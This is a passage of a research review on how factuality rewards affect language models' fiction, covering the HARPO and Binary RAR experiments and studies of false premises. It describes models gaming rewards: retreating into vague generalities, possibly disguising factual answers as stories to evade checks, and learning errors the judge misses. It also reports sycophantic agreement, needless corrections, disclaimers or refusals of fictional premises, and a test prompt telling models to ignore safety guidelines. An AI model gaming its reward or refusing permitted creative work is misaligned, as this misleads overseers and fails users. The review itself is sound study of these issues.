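The guarantee is weaker for fiction that draws on real history. Suppose half of a model's drafts for a historical novel contain five real-world details and half contain twenty, and each detail has an independent 5% chance of contradicting a document. About 77% of the sparse drafts pass, but only 36% of the detailed ones. With β at 0.003, exp(1/β) has 145 digits, so failing drafts almost disappear at the optimum, and sparse drafts make up 68% of what remains. The relative frequencies of error-free drafts are preserved, but the novels contain less history. Real training may not get anywhere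 near that optimum. The F1@K reward would push the same model toward including more facts.

This matters only when the gate lets a story prompt through, and none of these papers reports how often that happens.

### Texts that mix fact and invention

A historical novel is the clearest case where any yes-or-no decision about the prompt fails. Suppose a user wants a chapter set in besieged Leningrad with the history kept accurate, and the model writes, "On 8 September 1942, the day the Germans closed the ring, Vera Lunina counted the bread twice." The Germans closed the ring in 1941, so under Searle's test of what would count as a mistake, the year is an error but the invented Vera Lunina isn't. A gate that exempts the prompt misses the wrong year, while one that doesn't exempt it lets a support rule penalize Lunina and her bread as well. Gating each sentence wouldn't help either, because the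 error and the invention are in the same sentence. Only a decision about each claim would work, and it would have to take the user's request into account, because another user might want the siege to start a year late.

Satire poses the opposite problem, because text that should be exempt looks like factual reporting. "The Treasury confirmed on Tuesday that it will replace the pound with the biscuit" is a false statement about a real institution, written to imitate a news report. The exemption is easy to decide from a prompt that asks for a satirical article. It is harder for a gate that is given only a few sentences, and the better the imitation, the more likely the gate is to send them to the fact-checker. The exemption for satire should therefore be decided from the prompt, but any real events the piece relies on for its point should still be checked.

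A prompt gate usually classifies essays as factual, so the hypotheticals in them are checked too. An essay on rural health care might include the lines "Suppose a town of 9,000 people loses its only hospital. The nearest emergency room is now 50 miles away." The second sentence has no "if" and reads like a report. Song and colleagues criticize *FACTSCORE* and SAFE for extracting every statement, including hypotheticals, which can penalize a model unfairly. VeriScore's window includes the preceding sentence, so its extractor has a reasonable chance of recognizing this example as hypothetical. If the essay develops the scenario over two paragraphs, the word "suppose" soon falls outside the window.

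Stories can also spread false claims about the world. A user might ask for a bedtime story in which a kindly doctor explains how medicines work, and the doctor might wrongly tell the children that antibiotics cure the flu. This is only a character's line, but the request suggests that the children are supposed to learn from it. A blanket exemption for fiction would let the error pass. In a novel about a quack, however, the same line would be good characterization, and correcting it would damage the book. A gate's decision therefore has to depend on the story's purpose, because the sentence is the same in both cases.

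If the gate exempts anything that looks like fiction, a model could get around the check by answering factual questions with short stories in which a character makes the doubtful claims. Whether training would favor such answers depends on how exempt text is scored. F1@K would give them zero, while a rule that treats exempt text as error-free would give them full marks. No published experiment described here tested for this, and a relevance term like the one in Xilun Chen and colleagues' reward would discourage it.

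## Does factuality training lower the quality of creative writing?

Even if a gate kept every story away from the checker, training on factual answers could still change the stories a model writes. In the closest experiment, Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei (*HARPO*, 2026) trained a small model to hallucinate less and found that its creative writing got worse. But its general answers got worse by a larger proportion, and the reward measured faithfulness to a supplied text rather than the truth of claims about the world.

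### How HARPO rewards faithfulness and writing

The rewards come from HA-GRM, a copy of Qwen3-4B that Yu and colleagues trained for two tasks. The first is to mark every span of text in a response that the source text doesn't support, and the second is to pick the better of two responses to the same request. For the first task, they trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts. For the second, they used Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of chatbot requests.

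Marking spans this way in effect requires support from the supplied text only. HA-GRM does not run searches or extract atomic claims.

The hallucination reward for a response y is

R_hallu = 1 if HA-GRM marks nothing, and −|Ŝ|/|y| otherwise,

where |Ŝ| is the length of the marked text and |y| the length of the whole response. A summary with a tenth of its text marked scores −0.1, and one with a fifth marked scores −0.2. Removing the last marked span, however, lifts the score to 1. The rule is therefore close to all-or-nothing and, like Wang and colleagues' reward, it favors short responses.

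The writing reward, R_creat, comes from comparing the response with a reference answer for helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and novelty. HARPO adds it only if HA-GRM has marked nothing:

R = R_hallu + 1[nothing marked]·R_creat.

The obvious alternative is to average the two rewards. If the writing reward runs from 0 to 1, a beautifully written summary with a tenth of its text marked as hallucinated would average 0.45, and a badly written one with nothing marked would average 0.5, so good prose would almost make up for the hallucination. Under HARPO's rule, the same summaries score −0.1 and 1.

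HARPO also changes the mix of training prompts over time. At step t of T, the share of creative-writing prompts is 0.9·cos(πt/2T) + 0.05, so it starts at 95%, falls to 69% halfway through, and ends at 5%. Yu and colleagues start with creative prompts because these suit what the model can already do, and they keep a few until the end so that the model doesn't lose its writing ability.

### What happened to Qwen3-4B

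Yu and colleagues compared HARPO with three simpler kinds of training. The hallucination-only version used 3,669 summarization and question-answering prompts and only the hallucination reward. The writing-only version used 3,000 creative prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and only the writing reward. The "linear mix" used both sets of prompts and averaged the two rewards.

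| Version of Qwen3-4B | Summaries with hallucinations (%) | Answers with hallucinations (%) | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination-only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing-only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Linear mix | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |

The hallucination rates come from HA-GRM and cover summaries of 831 documents and answers to 2,556 questions. The last two columns come from Arena-Hard-v2.0, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard general ones.

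The hallucination-only version is the most informative about whether factuality training affects creative writing. Its training included no creative prompts and no reward for prose, yet its writing score dropped from 16.95 to 9.74 while the number of summaries with hallucinations dropped from 61 to 6. Writing-only training had the opposite effect. It more than doubled the writing score, but almost a quarter of the resulting model's summaries contained something the source didn't support.

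### The loss was not specific to fiction

The writing score fell by 43% of its original value, and the score on general requests fell by 53%. If the training had taught the model to avoid invention, the writing score should have fallen more than the other. The pattern looks more like a general decline in the quality of long answers.

Length may be part of the explanation. The hallucination-only model soon settled on short summaries, which Yu and colleagues describe as risk-averse, while the writing-only model's summaries kept growing throughout training. The published length measurements cover only summaries, but if the stories changed in the same way, a judge that favors longer stories would have lowered the hallucination-only model's score and raised the writing-only model's.

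The prompts themselves are another possible cause. A model trained only to summarize and answer questions from documents might get worse at other tasks under almost any reward. Separating the effect of the prompts from that of the reward would require training a model on the same 3,669 prompts with a reward that ignored hallucination. None of the published versions does this.

The stories recovered more easily than the general answers. The linear mix's direct reward for good stories raised the writing score to 28.83, above its original level, while the general score stayed at 5.63, about half its original level.

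The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once. If each of the 250 prompts is treated as an independent win or loss, then roughly speaking, chance in the choice of prompts could produce a difference of about six points between two scores in this range. The drop of 7.2 points is slightly larger than that, but this estimate leaves out variation between training runs. By the same standard, the writing scores of HARPO and the linear mix are indistinguishable. Yu and colleagues also report the hallucination-only comparison for just one model. HARPO raised the writing score on all five models tested, but on Qwen2.5-3B the gain was 0.33 points, less than a win on one more prompt would add.

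HA-GRM was both the training reward and the judge of hallucination, so the very low hallucination rates in the table warrant some caution. It detected only 61% of the RAGTruth test summaries that contained hallucinations, and a model trained against it could learn to make the kinds of error it misses. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the use of the same model for both roles as a limitation.

HA-GRM learned to judge writing from Arena-Hard-v2.0, the same benchmark the writing test comes from. This overlap may have inflated the writing scores of the three versions that received a writing reward. The hallucination-only version received no writing reward, so the overlap doesn't explain its drop.

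### Whether the gate or the order of training helped

HARPO's model kept almost all of the reduction in hallucination and still wrote better than the original, at least according to the judge. Yu and colleagues credit both the conditional writing reward and the changing mix of prompts. They also tried other orders:

- With creative and factual prompts in random order throughout, 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations and the writing score was 23.65.
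- With factual prompts first and creative ones later, the figures were 9.64% and 34.30.
- With HARPO's order, creative first, they were 1.08% and 27.54.

The random-order model did no better than the linear mix, which had no gate. This suggests that the order mattered more than the gate, although the description of the linear mix doesn't make clear which order it used. The model trained in the reversed order hallucinated more than it had before any training. Whatever the model was trained on last seems to have had the most influence. If that holds for larger models, the effect of a factuality reward on stories would depend heavily on what training follows it. A developer who finished with general preference training might then see little effect on stories and lose some of the gain in accuracy.

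It is unclear how the gate treated stories. Yu and colleagues define a hallucinated span as text that the input doesn't support, and a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper supports almost nothing in the resulting story. If HA-GRM applied this definition literally, it would mark nearly every sentence, and the story would get a reward close to −1 and lose the writing reward. The published formula makes no exception for creative prompts. HARPO's writing score went up, so many stories probably passed the gate, perhaps because HA-GRM had learned to mark spans only in summaries and answers. Wrongly marked stories could still partly explain why HARPO's writing score stayed so far below the writing-only score.

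### General ability under claim-by-claim rewards

HARPO's reward never checks claims against real-world facts. Tong Chen and colleagues did train models with rewards that do, and tested them on ten general benchmarks, none of which tests creative writing separately. The closest are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model rates long answers to open-ended requests. The table shows the scores; higher is better.

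| Training | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7 | 18.7 | 41.7 | 12.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore precision | 53.0 | 18.3 | 39.6 | 11.0 |
| RL with a general quality judge | 55.0 | 18.0 | 42.3 | 11.5 |
| RL with VeriScore | 42.2 | 14.9 | 38.4 | 11.7 |
| RL with Binary RAR | 53.9 | 17.9 | 43.0 | 12.5 |

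The VeriScore reward lowered the larger model's scores by 12.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.8 on Arena-Hard. Binary RAR reduced hallucination further but lowered each score by less than a point. The VeriScore reward lowered the smaller model's scores much less, so the size of the effect varies a lot even within one set of experiments.

Under the VeriScore reward, the larger model did clearly worse only on the two tests of long, open-ended answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 92.8 to 92.2, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, went from 83.5 to 83.4. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, it improved from 87.2 to 88.7. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss on long answers to reward hacking, such as the retreat into trivially true generalities described earlier. Stories are also long and open-ended, and a habit of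 preferring generalities to particulars would hurt them badly. But the experiment didn't score stories, so it is a conjecture that the habit carries over to them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the loss spread beyond factual questions. Lin and colleagues count only about 30% of the AlpacaEval instructions as fact-based. If the whole 12.5-point loss had fallen on those instructions, their score would have dropped by about 42 points, from around 55 to around 13. That is possible but not very likely, so the VeriScore reward probably made some answers to other requests worse too. The calculation is rough because the published score is corrected for length and isn't a plain average. The other requests include advice, emails and code as well as stories.

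Some of the gap between Binary RAR and VeriScore could come from when each training run ended. Chen and colleagues stopped training whenever a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, lost more than 10% on any general benchmark. They therefore used the benchmarks on which Binary RAR shows no decline to help choose which version of the model to report. The VeriScore model lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval, well beyond that limit, so the two runs may not have followed the rule in the same way.

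Even so, the comparison with HARPO is useful because both groups trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on Arena-Hard. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, hallucination-only training lowered the score from 11.16 to 5.29. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the score fell from 12.6 to 11.7 with the VeriScore reward and to 12.5 with Binary RAR. Penalizing hallucinations therefore doesn't always cause a large general loss. Chen and colleagues used varied requests from real users and stopped training early, while Yu and colleagues used only document-based tasks in their hallucination-only run. Either difference might explain why the score fell sharply in only one experiment.

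The Binary RAR model also kept its AlpacaEval score while giving shorter answers. Its win rate without the length correction was 59.3%, compared with 59.4% before training. An assistant can often leave out doubtful sentences without the reader losing anything, and a judge may even prefer the result. That seems harder to do in a story, where most of the text consists of details that no source supports.

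### Methods that reduce hallucination without training

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of reducing hallucination without changing the model's weights, so their results don't directly concern factuality rewards. They expected all three methods to suppress creativity, but the effects differed.

- In Chain of Verification (CoVe), the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them and then revises.
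- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how the model picks each word. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and DoLa favors words whose scores rise between an earlier layer and the last one.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt.

For stories, Banerjee and colleagues used a benchmark called CS4, which contains 50 writing instructions, each with between 7 and 39 constraints. GPT-4 writes a story from the instruction alone, and the model under test then revises it to meet the constraints. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion did this three times, with and without CoVe or DoLa. They didn't use RAG on stories because there is no obvious collection of documents to search.

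They measured convergent and divergent creativity separately. Convergent creativity is a coherence rating multiplied by the share of constraints the story satisfies, and neither method changed it much. Divergent creativity is supposed to capture originality. CoVe raised it by about 5–8% for the Llama models and about 2% for Mistral. DoLa lowered it by about 8% for the smaller Llama model and 2–3% for the other two models.

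The measure of divergent creativity is narrow. It multiplies together the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in a story that are distinct. A story with shares of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99 scores 0.86. Lowering the first share to 0.83 reduces the score by about 8%, as much as the largest loss under DoLa, and a reader might notice slightly more repetition. The score doesn't measure whether the plot is fresh or the characters are interesting, and longer stories usually score lower because they have more opportunities for repetition.

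CoVe's gain may also have little to do with checking facts. The model writes a second draft, and in a task with up to 39 constraints, its checking questions may well be about the constraints. A fair comparison would give the model a second draft without those questions. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't isolate the reason for the improvement.

They ran the same comparison on 199 programming problems, where divergent creativity means using techniques that don't appear in a set of human solutions. CoVe raised the score of the smallest Llama model by up to 12.5%, with smaller or mixed effects on the others. DoLa mostly lowered scores by 0.5–2.5%, and RAG changed them by between about −5% and +3%. They didn't measure how much each method reduced hallucination, so the results can't show how much creativity is lost for a given gain in accuracy.

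DoLa might have this effect because it subtracts an early layer's scores, which removes part of what makes the output varied. Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from each layer's activity whether a program would be original, and the early layers predicted it best. When they strengthened the five layers most linked to originality and weakened the five least linked to it, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity held steady. For stories, they tested this only on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The mechanism is specific to DoLa, and there is no reason to assume that a factuality reward would affect the same layers.

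### Is there a general trade-off between creativity and factuality?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) present the trade-off between factuality and creativity as a general law in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They write that models fine-tuned for factuality show "higher perplexity on open-ended creative tasks" and lower perplexity on factual questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

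This would be directly relevant evidence, but Mohsin and colleagues give neither a citation nor data for it. One of their two examples of such fine-tuning is RAG, which usually changes the prompt and not the model. Even if the claim is correct, it wouldn't show that the stories get worse, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts other people's stories. A model could become worse at that while writing stories readers like more, for example because it had settled into a distinctive style.

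The works that Mohsin and colleagues cite nearby don't supply the missing evidence. One is a paper by Nguyen and colleagues on min-p sampling, a method for choosing each next word. Another concerns temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable. Mohsin and colleagues write that higher temperatures bring more creativity and more hallucination. But Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, found only a weak correlation between temperature and novelty in stories. Temperature correlated moderately with incoherence and had no relationship with cohesion or typicality. They conclude that temperature influences creativity much less than people often claim. Changing the temperature also doesn't change the model's weights, so these results are little help in judging the effects of training.

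Mohsin and colleagues cite *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) for the idea that improvisation requires hallucination. The survey makes a much weaker claim, suggesting that hallucinations may contribute to creativity. It also reviews other people's research and doesn't include an experiment on factuality training.

Mohsin and colleagues also give an equation,

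A + α·C = κ,

where A is factual accuracy, C is creativity, α is a positive weight and κ is the model's total capacity. It follows that any gain in C must reduce A. But this is only because the equation assumes a fixed total, which is the point in dispute. Their own discussion of uncertainty weakens the case for fiction. They observe that when many continuations are valid, as in creative writing, a model can vary its output without becoming less correct.

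HARPO's results contradict the equation if it applies to every model. Qwen3-4B became both more faithful and, according to the judge, a better writer. A defender could reply that κ is an upper limit and that the original model was below it. In that case the trade-off should appear among well-trained models, and to some extent it does. The trained versions of Qwen3-4B, apart from the one with prompts in random order, line up as follows:

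| Version | Summaries with hallucinations (%) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-only | 0.72 | 9.74 |
| HARPO | 1.08 | 27.54 |
| Linear mix | 3.73 | 28.83 |
| Factual prompts first, creative later | 9.64 | 34.30 |
| Writing-only | 24.31 | 43.35 |

Rows with higher writing scores also have higher hallucination rates, but the size of the tradeoff varies enormously. Between the first two rows, the writing score rises by almost 18 points and the hallucination rate by 0.36 points. Between the last two, the writing score rises by 9 points and the hallucination rate by almost 15. On these figures, most of the harm to writing comes from ignoring writing quality completely during training. Each row is a single run, and the writing reward may have inflated every writing score except the first, so this pattern is only suggestive.

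Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related assumption in *Factuality on Demand*. They argue that creative writing, tutoring and brainstorming often benefit from richer content despite some factual risk, while medical and legal uses need caution. They therefore train a model to follow a factuality target in the prompt, such as 90% of facts correct. To make training examples, they have the model rate its confidence in each fact in a draft biography, then delete the least certain facts until the rest meet the target.

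Before this training, Mistral-7B never produced a biography with every fact correct, even when the prompt asked for it. Afterwards it succeeded 23.6% of the time. At the 90% target, success rose from 3.8% with prompting alone to 12.6%. Gong and colleagues mention creative writing as a motivation, but they tested only biographies. A factuality target also doesn't suit fiction, because a low target tolerates errors in a biography, while someone writing a story about Osgood Pell isn't asking for a text in which 10% of the facts are true. If the model's caution depends on an explicit target in the prompt, the training might not affect stories requested without one, though that would also need testing.

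### Comparing released models

Comparing released models' factuality and creative-writing scores doesn't work as a test for the trade-off, and the starting models in the HARPO experiments show why. Yu and colleagues ran the same tests on five released Qwen models before training them further.

| Released model | Summaries with hallucinations (%) | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.07 | 2.33 |
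| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.05 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.07 | 7.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.34 | 16.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.93 | 33.76 |

Within each generation, the models that hallucinate less also write better, probably because larger models tend to be better at both. Across generations, this relationship disappears. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B have almost the same hallucination rate, but the newer model's writing score is seven times as high.

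Scores that a developer publishes for a new model and its predecessor have the same weakness, because the developer may also have changed the model's size, its pretraining text, the human preferences it learns from and the usual length of its answers. If the new model were more accurate but wrote duller stories, the cause could be a factuality reward, but it could also be a preference for concise answers, which would remove both errors and atmosphere. If the new model did better on both accuracy and storytelling, the factuality reward might still have harmed its stories, because other changes could have improved them by more.

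## Do trained models correct, hedge or refuse fictional premises?

An overall writing score can hide a specific fault. A judge model might still prefer a well-plotted story that ends with a paragraph explaining that none of it happened. Suppose a user asks for a short story in which Napoleon wins the Battle of Waterloo. A model with too strong a habit of sticking to the record could spoil the result in several ways:

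- **Disclaimer:** after the last scene, it adds a note that Napoleon actually lost.
- **Correction:** it opens by saying that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then tells the story of the real battle.
- **Premise made false:** Marshal Ney celebrates the victory, then wakes in a ditch on the retreat to Paris.
- **Missing detail:** "the commander" beats "the enemy" on a wet summer day, and the story names no marshals, villages or regiments.
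- **Refusal:** it declines to write the story and offers a summary of the campaign.

Disclaimers and refusals are easy to count. When a story turns out to be a dream or leaves out names, it is harder to attribute that to training, because a human writer might make either choice.

Researchers have observed some of these behaviors, or similar ones, in trained models. But the studies below don't compare a model's fiction before and after training with a factuality reward, so they can't show whether such a reward makes the behaviors more common.

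### Stories in which nobody believes the premise

Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked whether models have a stable enough picture of the world to change part of it for a story. They had nine models judge 885 statements, which included facts, conspiracy theories, misconceptions, stereotypes and fiction. Five were open models chosen in December 2023, and four were OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4 Turbo.

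Four of Khatun and Brown's prompts asked in slightly different words whether a statement was true. In one, the user claimed to believe it. In a fifth prompt, the user claimed to believe it was false, so a consistent model should have reversed its answer. No model was perfectly consistent. GPT-3 tended to agree with the user either way, and said both that affirmative action in education is necessary and that it isn't. Khatun and Brown considered only GPT-4 Turbo and a small open model, zephyr-7b-alpha, reasonably stable.

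They then gave four of the models 20 statements, half conspiracy theories and half fiction, and asked for a 500-word story for each in which the statement was true. Zephyr's stories all had a similar outline, in which the world thinks the statement is false until somebody proves otherwise. In many of the stories by Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, one character believed the statement, and in some it remained only that character's belief. GPT-3.5 more often mentioned the statement without developing it, or ignored it. GPT-4 Turbo mostly did as asked.

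For the fiction statements, all four models used the same plot, in which unicorns don't exist until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. No story was set in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals.

Khatun and Brown conclude that the models lack the kind of worldview that fiction requires, but the shared plot may have a simpler explanation. A very short story needs an event, and discovering a unicorn is an obvious choice when the prompt singles out the existence of unicorns. People given the same prompt might often write that story too, but the study had no human comparison. The stories in which the statement remained a personal belief are better evidence of a problem, because they didn't follow the prompt. Khatun and Brown don't report how many of these there were, and results from models released in 2023 or earlier are weak evidence about current ones.

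The refusals in this study probably had little to do with accuracy. GPT-3.5 refused to write stories based on some of the harsher stereotypes but wrote them from conspiracy theories and fiction. If it had refused because the statements were false, it should have refused the conspiracy theories too, so safety training is the more likely cause.

### The argument for starting from a base model

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, argue that assistant training makes models worse at fiction. At Pageshift Entertainment, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books. They started from a base model because assistant training usually encourages models to be truthful, honest and direct. A novelist has to make things up, and may need a narrator who misleads the reader or a character who lies. Novelists also withhold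 information that an assistant would normally supply. Zierstek and colleagues expected strong assistant habits to turn narration into explanation or moral commentary. For example, the model might write that a character was lying about some bread, where a novelist would show her pushing it under the mattress.

Researchers gave their own model, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the same 360 book requests and scored the first chapters on seven criteria drawn from narrative theory. Their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude on four. One of the biggest gaps was in leaving the main questions open at the end of the chapter, which their model did 32.2% of the time and each of the others less than 8%. They hypothesize that the gap exists because assistants learn to resolve uncertainty.

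Their main experiments don't test it. The three models differ in size, in pretraining and in whether they received the book training, and any of these could account for the gap. A proper test would give the same book training to the base and assistant versions of one model. Even that would measure the effect of assistant training as a whole, including its effects on tone and safety, and a factuality reward may be only a small part of that training or absent from it.

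When writing historical fiction, Zierstek and colleagues' model sometimes inserts real historical figures that the story doesn't need. A support rule would encourage this, but they didn't use a factuality reward. They suspect that the base model had already seen some instruction-style data, partly because it could still solve about half of a set of school mathematics problems after the book training. Whatever the cause, unnecessary real people in a model's stories are not in themselves a sign of factuality training.

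Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, using questions instead of stories. They tested 18 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each prompt presented a falsehood in one of 19 ways, such as "Suppose London is the capital of France" or "My professor believes the capital of France is London." A model counted as accepting the falsehood only if it then agreed that London was the capital and denied that Paris was. Instruction-tuned models tended to accept falsehoods less often than base models, and larger models less often than smaller ones.

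This fits the idea that assistant training makes models less willing to go along with a false premise, but rejecting the falsehood is the right response to most of the 19 wordings. Even after "Suppose London is the capital of France", it isn't clear whether the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" refers to the real world or the imagined one. A request for a story usually makes this much clearer.

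### Following a text that contradicts the record

*FaithEval* (Ming and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can answer from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. Its title gives the example of a text in which the Moon is made of marshmallows. A model asked what the Moon is made of should then answer "marshmallows". According to a summary in *HalluLens* (2025), another hallucination benchmark, models often fell back on common knowledge instead.

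*FaithEval* also contains passages that don't answer the question and sets of documents that disagree. A model may therefore need to challenge one passage and accept another, so making it more trusting wouldn't solve the whole problem.

Sometimes the correction is wrong. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was told that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China. Asked who lives in Russia, it answered that Li Wei does not, because the name is Chinese, and concluded that neither does. No historical record shows where this Li Wei lives. The model overrode the user's premise with a stereotype about names, and it could do the same to an invented character.

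In the same paper, models were better at recalling facts in English, French, Swahili and Turkish than in the other languages tested, but they also made more errors in following counterfactual passages in those four languages. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between recall and following the context. But languages differ in many other ways, including how much text the models saw during training, so the comparison doesn't show that improving a model's recall would make it worse at accepting a premise.

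Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, gave models problems that required combining a counterfactual premise with their stored knowledge. The models often relied on the stored knowledge alone. Simple fine-tuning often failed to fix this and damaged that knowledge.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025), half of the 10,000 training examples have passages that contradict common knowledge. If every passage were true, the model could get its reward by recalling facts without using the passage.

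Factuality training on ordinary questions doesn't teach a model whether to follow the user's premise or the factual record when they conflict. Adding alternate histories to the training data, and rewarding the model for accepting their premises, might teach it when to do each. This is an inference from the design of the rewards, and it would need to be tested.

### Correcting false premises in ordinary requests

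Whether a model corrects a user depends heavily on the form of the request. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 false premises in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. One prompt asked for the key features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car came out in 2012. When the prompts contained only the premise and a simple request, eight models corrected 80% to 99% of the errors.

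The researchers, led by Zixuan Chen, then added task details to prompts containing the same premises. The user might claim to be writing a literature review, specify a format and ask the model to stick to the request. Models now accepted between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of the premises they had previously corrected. These figures are high partly because the researchers tried up to ten versions of each prompt and counted a premise as accepted if the model accepted it in any version. In a separate test of the full task framing, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the premises without hedging, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%.

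Limits on what the response could contain had much more effect than information about the user. On average across six models, asking the model not to add extra material raised the acceptance rate by 10 percentage points, and a length limit raised it by 9. Describing the user's situation raised it by less than half a point.

A request for a story also specifies a form and often a length, and leaves little room for commentary, so it might reduce corrections in the same way. Fewer corrections would be an advantage in fiction. This is an extrapolation, because none of the templates asks for a story.

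The kind of error also mattered. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 68% of the premises about product versions that don't exist, but only 28% of those that credited an achievement to the wrong person. A model has less knowledge that conflicts with an invented thing, such as a fictional lighthouse keeper, than with a changed fact, such as a victorious Napoleon, so alternate histories may be more likely to prompt a correction.

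Zixuan Chen and colleagues also tested whether the task framing kept Qwen3.5-9B from detecting the errors. They measured how improbable the wording of each false premise was under the model, with and without the framing, and the two sets of results were almost perfectly correlated (0.96). This suggests that the model still detected the errors and that the framing changed only how it responded to them.

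They then computed the average difference between the model's internal activations when it corrected a premise and when it accepted one. Adding this difference during generation raised the correction rate on 134 previously accepted premises from 0% to 58%. The method makes the same adjustment for every prompt, whether or not the user wants a correction, so it could cause needless corrections in fiction. The researchers didn't test it on stories. The adjustment also lowered the model's accuracy on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning from 78% to 61%.

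Correcting false premises can be harder than the results on plain prompts suggest. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which even models trained for the task had trouble identifying and refuting false assumptions in questions. Some premises in *Knowing but Not Correcting* are blatantly false, such as that Elon Musk is the president of Stanford, which may help explain the high correction rates.

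### When a correction comes from safety training

Another experiment in *Knowing but Not Correcting* shows why it is hard to distinguish the effects of factuality training from those of safety training. In one version of the prompts, the user told the model to state the premise as fact, without caveats. In another, the user also told it to ignore any safety guidelines and not to question the premise. The table shows the percentage of false premises that each model accepted without hedging.

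| Model | Told to omit caveats | Also told to ignore safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0 | 38.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.0 | 30.7 |

The more forceful prompt led all four models to accept fewer premises. Zixuan Chen and colleagues think that its mention of safety guidelines triggered refusals learned in safety training, and that corrections accompanied those refusals. Other differences in wording could have contributed.

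If this explanation is right, a user who asks for an alternate history and adds "ignore your guidelines and don't correct me" could get more corrections than one who only asks for the story. The cause would be the wording of the request, not a factuality reward. None of these studies isolates the effect of such a reward, which would require keeping the safety training the same and varying only the reward.

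### How a factuality reward could change fiction

A factuality reward could lead to the behaviors listed at the start in at least three ways. In each, a model learns something useful on factual prompts and then applies it to fiction, though this second step is conjecture.

Binary RAR gives full marks to "I don't know" because that answer contradicts nothing. The Qwen3-8B model that Tong Chen and colleagues trained with it abstained on 55.2% of the short factual questions in PopQA. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of responses. The published figures imply that correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%, so most of the abstentions replaced errors. The model also abstained on 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

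In longer answers, the trained models also said when they were unsure about a particular fact. If that habit carried over to fiction, a narrator might say that the details of Osgood Pell's childhood are unclear, even though the model is free to invent them.

However, the abstention depended on the instructions. The 55.2% figure comes from a test in which the model was told to say "I don't know" when uncertain. When it was asked for a best guess instead, the trained model got 20.6% of the PopQA questions right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it could still produce the answers it had been withholding. A request for a story invites the model to supply details at least as clearly as a request for a best guess does.

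Factuality rewards may favor vague or sparse text. Binary RAR training cut the average number of unsupported claims per biography from 21.2 to 5.0, with hardly any loss of correct ones. If a model cut unsupported details from its fiction in the same way, very little of the story would remain.

If the VeriScore-trained model kept to safe generalities in fiction too, it would write that life on the coast was hard instead of writing that Wilmot Dace lost two fingers to a winch.

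A model may not treat biographies and stories alike. In a biography, it may leave out a birthplace because several towns seem plausible and only one is correct, whereas any plausible town is acceptable in a story. The model's fiction might not change if it learned to avoid statements that could be wrong, but would suffer if it learned to avoid specific names and dates in general.

Some of the real user prompts in the training data may contain false assumptions. Under Binary RAR, a response that accepts such an assumption gets 0 if the retrieved documents contradict it, and one that corrects it can get 1. Training would then make corrections more frequent, which is what a user asking about the 2008 Model S needs. But if the data never included a false premise that the user wanted to keep, the model would have no examples of when to leave one alone. The published results don't show how many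 training prompts contained false premises or whether corrections became more common.

### Reasons to expect little change

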